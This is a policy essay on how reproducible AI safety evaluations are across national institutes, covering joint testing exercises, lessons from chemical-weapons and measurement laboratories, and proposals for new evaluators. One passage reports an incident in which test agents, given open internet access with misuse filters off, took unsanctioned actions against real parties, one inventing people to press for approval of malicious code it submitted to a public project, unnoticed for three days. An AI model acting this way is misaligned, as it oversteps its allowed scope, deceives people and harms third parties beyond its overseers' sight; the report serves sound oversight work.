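In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same thing with the same staff, equipment and method. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the same thing. Even one laboratory gets some variation when it tests a model, because the software usually picks each word of an answer partly at random. Results can vary further between laboratories because each has its own prompts, scaffolds, graders, computers and tacit skill.

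If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = variance within a laboratory + variance between laboratories

In an invented example, repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and laboratories differ from one another with a standard deviation of 6. The total variance of a single result is 9 + 36 = 45. The difference between single results from two laboratories has twice that variance, 90, and so a standard deviation of about 9.5. Multiplying by 1.96 shows that two laboratories testing the same model would get results within about 18.6 points of each other 95% of the time. One could report 45% and the other 63% for the same model. Two runs in the same laboratory would be within about 8.3 points of each other 95% of the time.

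Averaging ten runs at each laboratory would shrink the expected range only from 18.6 points to 16.8, because averaging does not reduce the variation between laboratories. If the laboratories instead agreed on their methods and halved that variation, single runs would fall within 11.8 points of each other.

Differences between laboratories matter less when each compares an old model with a new one, because a laboratory applies the same methods to both and most of its bias cancels. The bias does not cancel when a laboratory tests whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, the two laboratories in the example would give it opposite advice.

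### Ten members and three exercises

Few figures exist for how much results vary between laboratories, and the most useful ones come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. At the launch, they reviewed their first joint test, and funders committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

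CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members agreed to a new name and mandate around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became coordinator for 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on, including that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. The American institute later took its third name since the Network began, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

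The Network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies what each member did, based on the exercise reports. The table gives the main roles.

| Exercise | Led by | Ran the models | Other members' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | The same three | Advice and discussion |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Translation, human grading, a French set of cyber tests, analysis |
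| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU; France and South Korea ran variations | New tasks from France and Kenya, translation, human grading, analysis of transcripts |

### November 2024: three institutes test one model

The first exercise came closest to a true test of reproducibility. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on the same public questions. One set contained school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would invent answers.

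| Institute | Mathematics (%) | Reading comprehension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its answers. After they corrected these differences, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

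The differences in reading comprehension scores were partly deliberate, because the institutes wanted to see how much the prompt mattered. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions, while the American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, about 19 times the two published margins of error combined. The British margin implied that the score was accurate to within half a point, but evidently neither margin covered the choice of prompt.

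The mathematics result is encouraging because most of the disagreement had a cause that people could find and fix. But the experts met every week, could read one another's logs, and used tests so easy for current models that the members called them probably saturated. Laboratories working under separate confidentiality agreements might never discover that they were reading answers differently. Agreement between laboratories that have debugged their code together is also weaker evidence than agreement between teams that worked independently.

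### February 2025: ten languages

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English to test whether a model's safeguards hold in other languages. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each response was acceptable, and native speakers at the institutes then graded the responses themselves. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average one model gave an acceptable response 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, particularly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

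Singapore ran the tests, so the differences between languages should not come from ten different computer set-ups, but they could come from the graders. Kenyans graded the Kiswahili responses and the French graded the French ones, so a strict group of graders would make the model look less safe in their language. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in the responses, which leaves less than a fifth for other causes. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had too few graders for much cross-checking.

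The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In most of these disagreements, the judge had accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be DNA tested. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and advised consulting a professional, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

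Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. This time the members agreed on the prompts and on using Inspect before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time because they didn't have to reconcile results, as they had to in November.

### July 2025: agents

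The third exercise tested agents and had two strands. The first covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in total. The tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to send money or e-mail without doing so.

The criteria for passing depended on the task. The agent had to refuse harmful requests from users and avoid carrying out malicious instructions hidden in files. If a harmless request was ambiguous, the agent could pass by asking the user what they meant. In English, the pass rate across the two models was about 40%. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates across languages of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one.

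Two other models served as judges. On average, one disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. Some disagreements were over what the task meant. In one, the user wanted to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and the judges took the request to be harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

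Even the reported results of a single run can differ. Canada's section of the report gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, and France's gives 60%. Perhaps France excluded responses that nobody could grade from the total, which would explain the difference of about three points.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking and programming tasks. They all started with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words). Each institute then varied different settings.

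Over ten attempts at each task in the easier set of 79, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 39 tasks, and the other on 45. Two laboratories that each made one attempt per task could therefore get noticeably different lists of successes. The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Most of the changes in settings had surprisingly little effect. When the institutes took away the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, although newer models make much better use of higher limits. Temperature mattered for one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one. They identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis and as Model F in their list of lessons.

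Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem, appearing in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task required a file from the internet that anyone could open in an ordinary browser, but the agents' virtual machine could not find the address. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts. The instructions for another task gave the file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Agents could sometimes work around such faults, so the faults don't explain every failure in which they appeared. But a laboratory with different network rules might have recorded successes on the first task and concluded that the models were better hackers.

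### What the exercises did not test

The members were mainly studying methods, and they warned that their samples were small. The strand on fraud and leaks had 156 tasks per language, each run once. For a single model with a pass rate near 40%, that gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, even without any differences between laboratories. Most of the models were open-weight, and most of the tasks came from public collections. None of the exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control.

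More importantly, no exercise asked several institutes to elicit a frontier model's abilities separately and then compare their conclusions. In the third exercise, the institutes shared a baseline but divided the variations among themselves, and the main results are reported by model and setting, not by institute. The British and American institutes both tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in 2026 and placed it behind the best closed models. This agreement is some reassurance about their broad judgement, but they used different tests, so their scores can't be used to measure how far two laboratories would differ on the same test.

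Three laboratories are also too few to estimate how much results vary between laboratories. The three reading scores of November 2024 have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If laboratories' results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. If ten laboratories' scores had the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points. The Network has ten members, so it could get a useful estimate if all of them independently tested the same model.

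There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues found none by November 2026, more than a year after the third, and AISI did not announce another when it reported on the July 2026 Seoul meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has published its guidance on automated tests, which should remove some differences in method. An obvious next step would be for several laboratories to follow the guidance separately and compare their scores.

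### Knowledge that the hubs lack

The second exercise needed skills that the evaluators in London and Berkeley could not supply alone. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese responses, found that translation software confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of its output. The graders also had a legal problem with one prompt, which was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt tested nothing there. The same request could still be unlawful in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

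Graders also have to recognize indirect refusals. Vij and colleagues note that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers often avoid saying no directly because it would be impolite. A grader who counted only direct refusals would miss these and overstate the model's compliance.

In the third exercise, the smaller model's pass rate on tasks involving sensitive information was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders read the transcripts and found that the agents were often trying to do the harmful task but failing to operate the translated tools. They concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous in Farsi as they improved. A London evaluator who could not read Farsi might have made the dangerous mistake of concluding from the pass rate that the model was safer in Farsi.

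Kenya's institute contributed ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. Some involved M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya. When Singapore's team adapted the tasks for Hindi, it replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service, because few Indians would encounter the fraud described in a literal translation.

The British institute could probably hire enough Farsi or Kiswahili speakers in London to handle translation. Those hires would help less with knowledge that goes out of date, such as how fraudsters in Nairobi are currently approaching their victims, which is easier to learn from people who live there. Even a national institute may have to look elsewhere for help. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names five outside organisations whose researchers contributed to the Australian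 work.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study from outside the Network, collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages and compared them with an AI judge's. The judge agreed fairly well with people about which of two answers was better, but less well when it rated a single answer, especially in Bengali and Odia. The judge is now an old model, but the third exercise found the worst disagreements in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which suggests that the problem did not disappear with newer models.

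Each side therefore has something the other lacks, but they don't have equal control. Adan and colleagues point out that Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own judge models and rules. They found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili thus had little control over the tools that were making them. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models either, so money alone can't explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

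Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, Spanish researchers used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. African clinicians were credited as authors for collecting the images, but others designed the study and did the analysis, even though the analysis needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. In another, Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled its grant-funded computing power, its tests and its results. The sample is small, and the link Adan and colleagues find between independence and control of computing power is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Still, the ultrasound project is good evidence that an institution needs more than cheap hardware to become an evaluator.

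### How chemists and measurement institutes do it

Other fields have had to make results from many countries comparable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, relies on designated laboratories in different countries. When a sample collected by inspectors needs outside analysis, at least two of these laboratories must analyse it. The laboratories also receive blank and control samples, which help to expose contamination and mistakes.

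Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, in which they have to identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. To qualify, a laboratory needs the top grade in at least two of three consecutive tests and at least the second-highest grade in the other. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test. Designated laboratories have to keep taking these tests and can lose their status if they do badly.

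National measurement institutes, which look after standards for quantities such as mass and time, use a different system. In 1999, institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's measurements and certificates. They take part in comparisons in which several institutes measure the same object or similar samples. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish

degree of equivalence = institute's result − reference value

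together with its uncertainty. If the reference value is 100.00 grams and an institute reports 100.03, the result is consistent with the reference as long as the uncertainty of the difference is, say, 0.04 grams. If the uncertainty is only 0.01, the institute has probably made a mistake or claimed too much precision. Other institutes also review its methods and its claims about what it can measure.

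AI evaluators could quite easily meet one condition of these systems, a shared reference sample. Every laboratory can have an identical copy of an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, and check that it has not changed. But unlike a nerve agent, any fixed model soon becomes outdated, so a laboratory that scored well on Llama 3.1 in 2024 might still be unable to elicit the full capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

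Evaluators also have no known answer to check their results against. The OPCW's organisers know what they put in the sample, but nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so ten laboratories that agree on a score may all have missed the same ability. Organisers could train a model to have a hidden ability and see which laboratories find it, though a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in normal training.

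Evaluators also have no standard unit like the gram. A 40% pass rate is meaningful only in relation to the tasks tested, so laboratories can compare scores directly only if they use the same tasks. But sharing tasks conflicts with the need to keep questions out of training data. According to FedScoop, for example, Scale AI kept the 600 questions of its chemistry test for the American institute out of models' reach so that governments could trust the results.

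One solution is to test all the models in one place. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, begun in July 2026, in which the American standards agency tests models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. Because one agency does all the testing, model providers can compare their results fairly, but the programme does not show whether a laboratory in another country would have reached the same result.

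The chemical laboratories' tests also have consequences, because designation carries legal status under a treaty. An AI evaluator that performed badly in a joint exercise would lose no legal status, and one that did not take part would lose nothing. Even with a treaty, open tests do not guarantee that laboratories will be spread evenly across regions. For most of the OPCW system's history, neither Africa nor Latin America had a designated laboratory.

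## Proposals for spreading evaluation

Spreading evaluation among more organisations could increase the chances of catching a dangerous fault, allow the work to continue if one organisation lost access or changed its purpose, and give more countries reason to trust the results. It would probably also duplicate work, spread experts thinly, and create more places where a model could leak or a test could go wrong.

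### How much more several evaluators would catch

If three evaluators each have a 0.6 chance of catching a dangerous fault in a model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.064 (0.4³). The chance that at least one catches it is therefore 0.936.

Evaluators who trained together and use the same software probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the fault falls in a blind spot that all three share, and that otherwise each misses it independently with probability 0.25. One evaluator alone still has a 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 chance of catching it, but for three together

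chance of detection = 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) = 0.7875

| Evaluators | Unrelated mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.80 |

Two evaluators with unrelated mistakes do better than any number of evaluators with the shared blind spot, who can never get above 0.8. Independence therefore matters more than the number of evaluators. A laboratory in Nairobi that ran AISI's tests with AISI's scaffold and judge model would add little to what AISI already knows. It could add much more by writing its own tasks and having Kiswahili speakers read the transcripts.

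Laboratories need common methods to get comparable scores, but using the same methods gives them the same blind spots. As a compromise, every laboratory could run the same baseline test and then spend the rest of its time on its own methods. The institutes did roughly this in the cybersecurity strand of their July 2025 exercise.

More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a danger that isn't there, three independent evaluators will produce at least one false report 14% of the time. Somebody then has to investigate the report, and a developer that has dealt with several false ones may take the next one less seriously.

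### Resilience and legitimacy

AISI's 17-day loss of access to new American models is the obvious reason to have other evaluators in reserve. A change of government can have a similar effect. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and gave national security, innovation and American competitiveness more weight in its mission. An institute in another country could continue work that the American one dropped.

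Adding institutes helps only if the same event doesn't stop them all. If the White House asked developers to withhold a model from every foreign tester, nine foreign institutes would have no more access than one. Institutes that test open-weight models would be unaffected by such a request, though they would be testing weaker models.

The argument about legitimacy is partly about who decides which dangers to test for. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes the risks of a model, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from the risks of its deployment, which depend on the institutions that use it. A model could pass every frontier test and still harm people through a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI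 infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

More evaluators would address only some of these harms. They could discover that a medical translation model fails in a language nobody had tested. They would be less able to help someone who can't appeal an automated welfare decision, because the fault is in the welfare office's rules. Orembo's complaint would also still apply if new evaluators copied London's list of threats.

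### Thin teams and tests that go wrong

Splitting up a good team could cancel the gain from independence. Suppose that one large team has a 0.8 chance of catching a fault. If it splits into three independent teams with a 0.5 chance each, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 0.875. If the smaller teams have only a 0.4 chance each, the combined chance is 0.784, slightly below the original 0.8. It is better to add people who would not otherwise be evaluators, as new hubs do.

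Spreading evaluation also makes security harder. If each of twenty laboratories had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Remote access avoids most of this risk, but it does not reduce the risk that a test itself causes harm.

That nearly happened at AISI in July 2026, during a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network. To measure the most the agents could do, the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in ten of the 122 runs. The exercise tested seven models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for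 its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. General security monitoring eventually detected it, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope.

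AISI has a security team and far more staff than a new institute would have. If it could miss this for three days, a laboratory with five testers might miss it for much longer. This is a good reason not to let every new laboratory run unrestricted frontier models on a live network, but a much weaker reason to stop them testing on isolated machines or for dangers that don't involve an agent attacking anything.

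Other evaluators can also learn from AISI's mistakes, because it published them. AISI now intends to require a justification for internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could reach. Wählisch wants the new German institute to adopt similar controls and an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. AISI plans to ask METR for an outside review.

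### New national and regional institutes

Germany has gone furthest of the countries now building an institute. Its National Security Council decided to set one up on 8 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about attacks on banks. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* reports that the German government at first could not get access to Mythos. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted world-class experts who could test such models quickly and advise the government.

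*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes an institute that will evaluate models and advise but not regulate. It began as a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security for cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency for safety. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrates the safety work with a self-driving car that recognises an obstacle too late and a medical system that overlooks a tumour. Staff who can check for such errors would still have a lot to learn before they could test an agent for loss of control, which some of the German proposals would have the institute cover.

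The arrangement may also make developers cautious. German interest groups want the institute to be clearly separate from regulators so that companies will trust it, but the Federal Network Agency is due to be Germany's main enforcer of the EU's AI Act. The Federal Office for Information Security says that the institute will do no regulatory work, but companies may still worry that the regulator could see their results.

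Four cities competed to host the institute. According to Wählisch, Munich had technology companies and researchers, Darmstadt had cybersecurity expertise, Saarbrücken had a computer science cluster, and Berlin had the ministries. *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), citing Politico, reported in August that the government had chosen Berlin, although Pralle and colleagues still consider the long-term location undecided. Berlin makes sense if the main problem is getting officials to act on findings, but Munich might have been better if it is hiring engineers.

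The institute formally opened on 31 August. Two months later, the government intended to expand it step by step but had no concrete plans for its long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). So far the institute has a mandate to study and advise, and it relies on the staff, computers and secure rooms that the two agencies can spare.

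The most serious doubt about the German institute is whether it can hire good enough staff. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, calls the staff's technical level the decisive factor and says that only people of international standing could evaluate models on equal terms with the developers. It wants the institute to work like a start-up inside government. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that Bitkom also wants salaries outside the public pay scales. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a limited company owned by the federal government, which could have more financial freedom. If the institute only hired evaluators away from London, Europe would have no more of them than before.

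A Berlin institute can recruit people who would never have moved to London. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI attracted top technical staff while paying less than private companies. The institute can also start by evaluating open-weight models.

Wählisch worries instead that good research might lead to no action. An institute without legal powers can't make a company delay a release, and it may lose access if it criticises a company too strongly. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when the public should hear about a danger. The government could do this without making the institute a regulator, by requiring another agency to respond to the institute's warnings.

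*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one safety institute for the continent, a policy focus on the people most vulnerable to harm, public education, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. The paper found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states it examined. It found no dedicated safety institute on the continent, so it evidently did not count the Kenyan body that takes part in the Network.

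As of December 2026, there still seems to be no African institute. The closest equivalent is a smaller project in Eswatini, where the national standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched a centre for AI safety and standards on 27 October. The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the partners plan shared assessment methods, a summit in July 2027 and a testing laboratory, which is only a proposal so far.

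African governments have previously announced bodies that did not materialise. *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026) describes a study which found that governments were writing strategies faster than they were building the institutions to carry them out. For example, none of the bodies in Zimbabwe's AI strategy was operating yet. The study proposes a fund of $200 million over five years for AI governance in Africa. That is $40 million a year, less than half of AISI's budget, and evaluation would get only part of it. Divided among 54 countries, the full $40 million would come to about $740,000 each. These figures support the case for the single institute that Segun and colleagues want, perhaps with small national teams to supply languages and local knowledge.

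### Dividing the work within the Network

Wählisch also argues that a new institute "needs a job of its own". If the whole Network followed this principle, each member would concentrate on one or two fields and share its tests and findings with the rest. The members have already begun to divide the work informally, with Singapore having led on fraud and data leaks and Britain on hacking.

In an invented example, the ten members have 20 evaluators each and want to cover five fields. If every member covers every field, each has four people per field. If each member picks one field, two teams of 20 can cover each field. Both arrangements put 40 people on each field, but a team of 20 can include specialists and train newcomers more easily than a team of four. Having two teams per field also keeps most of the benefit of a second opinion. If each team has a 0.6 chance of catching a fault and their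 mistakes are unrelated, the probability that at least one would catch it is 0.84.

Specialisation would make better use of the members' existing staff and computers, though it wouldn't add any. For instance, fewer laboratories would need the strictest security, because only two would handle biological test material. The Network doesn't seem to have agreed on a formal division of fields.

A government may be reluctant to depend on another country for warnings about biological weapons. Its partner might lose access, change its mandate or keep a finding secret. Assigning each field to two members reduces this danger, particularly if they are in different political blocs. Members could also keep one or two people in each field who know enough to question the specialists' results.

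The division could also make existing inequalities permanent. If Kenya's specialty were Kiswahili translation, its staff might never run a model. A better division would give Kenya a subject, such as mobile payment fraud, and let it design the tests, run them and decide how to score them.

Developers could save the Network work by having one trusted body test their models and then sharing the results. Scale AI, an American company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, announced such a scheme with the American institute in 2025. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing systems. The scheme was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so an institute that relied on it would have been least likely to see the results it most needed. Governments that all relied on the same results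 would also have no independent test to compare them with.

### Staff exchanges among middle powers

Britain has promoted closer cooperation among rich, technically capable countries without the leading AI companies. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada, and said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos.

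In May 2026, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which their institutes share information and research. It would also "open the door to staff exchanges" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They will work on common security standards, exchange sensitive reports, and regularly discuss frontier models and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and joint evaluations (St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026).

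Staff exchanges are the proposal most likely to spread tacit skill, as visits did for the Glasgow physicists. Evaluators from Ottawa or Canberra could watch AISI's staff decide whether a model had cheated and ask for their reasons on the spot. They would also return with contacts.

Teaching visitors would take experienced staff away from urgent work, but the time lost could be quite small. If AISI hosted five visitors at a time for six months each, it would train ten a year. If each visitor took up a fifth of a colleague's time, teaching them would occupy the equivalent of one full-time evaluator, out of a technical staff of more than 100. The visitors would also do some useful work, though perhaps not in their first month.

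It is harder to answer the complaint that these pacts leave out the countries with the fewest evaluators. Britain and Canada plan to exchange some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Germany and Kenya are not members, so even a German visitor might be unable to see some of the most interesting results. AISI could offer visitors from outside the alliance a placement on open-weight models, where it has fewer secrets to protect and can teach most of the same skills.

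The pacts would give a middle power skills and some information, but not access to an American company's model. Kendall said that the cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

### Accredited private auditors

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to build up an industry of private evaluators. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories and inspectors, would certify firms that met those requirements. Inspect would be the common software. Certified firms could sell their services to government and private companies. Britain has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still arguing for the certification scheme in November 2026. AISI would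 need a wider mandate to take part, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Fees and contracts would pay for people, computers and secure rooms. Accreditation would add some assurance about quality, but it would not give an auditor the right to examine anything, so it works best alongside a law or contract that does. Lawmakers in California and Illinois have taken up third-party audits of large developers. The wording of such laws will affect where the auditors work. If an audit consists mainly of reading documents and testing models remotely, a firm in Lima could do it as well as one in San Francisco, provided the law accepted foreign accreditation.

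The main difficulty is money, because an auditor could have the same kind of conflict of interest as Accenture. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. An auditor's employees may also own shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

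Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million a year for a leading company, so five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. Even $50 million is more than half of AISI's budget. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none became too close to one company. The proposal is based on Germany's TÜV system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

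The fund would remove the direct payment from client to auditor, but developers would still finance the system and could threaten to leave it. A government could prevent this by making contributions compulsory, or could pay the assessors from taxes. Neither change would determine which assessors get the work. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors should have a record of red-teaming, and most groups with that experience are in the existing hubs. New firms could qualify without such a record by passing a proficiency test in which they must find an ability planted in a model.

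A market might not spread evaluators out, either. Auditors may settle near the developers for the same reasons that evaluators already do, and the evaluators in London would probably win much of the British work. To get auditors elsewhere, the fund or the government would have to reserve some contracts for tests that need local languages or knowledge.

### Training outside the hubs

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, argue that Africa needs its own experts, both to deal with the risks and to take a larger part in international decisions. They want the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group on the subject.

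Two training efforts have begun. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched a research hub in September 2025, partly to build skills (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). A senior British official hoped it would become a "centre of gravity" for African research, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. The centre in Eswatini also plans courses for standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff. These courses might produce competent inspectors of AI in banks and hospitals, but people testing frontier agents would need further practice with experienced evaluators, through a fellowship or an exchange.

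Trained people may leave any new hub. Suppose a programme trains ten evaluators a year and a fifth of the local group moves away each year. The group will grow until departures equal arrivals, which happens at 50 people. If half leave each year, it will never get above 20. Halving the departure rate eventually has the same effect on the group's size as doubling the number of trainees, and it may be cheaper because experienced teachers are scarce.

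People are more likely to stay if there is a good job for them locally. A fellowship in Cape Town could, for example, guarantee two years of paid work at a local laboratory afterwards. Funders could also let fellows spend part of that time in London to learn from experienced evaluators without giving up their post at home. Some would still leave, but they might send advice and introductions to those who stayed.

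### What each proposal supplies

The table assumes that each proposal gets enough money to work as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Skilled people | Access to models | Computing power | Secure facilities | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New institutes | Some, if they recruit beyond the hubs | Open-weight and public models; others only if developers agree | Yes | Yes | To study and advise |
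| Specialisation in the Network | No new people, but larger teams in each field | Only through members that already have it | No | Fewer laboratories need the strictest kind | No |
| Exchanges and pacts | Yes, a few each year | Some findings, seldom the models | No | Advice on security | No |
| Accredited auditors | Yes, by paying for jobs | Only with a law or contract | Yes, from fees or a fund | Yes, as a condition of accreditation | Only with a law or contract |
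| Training and fellowships | Yes, if graduates stay | No | No | No | No |
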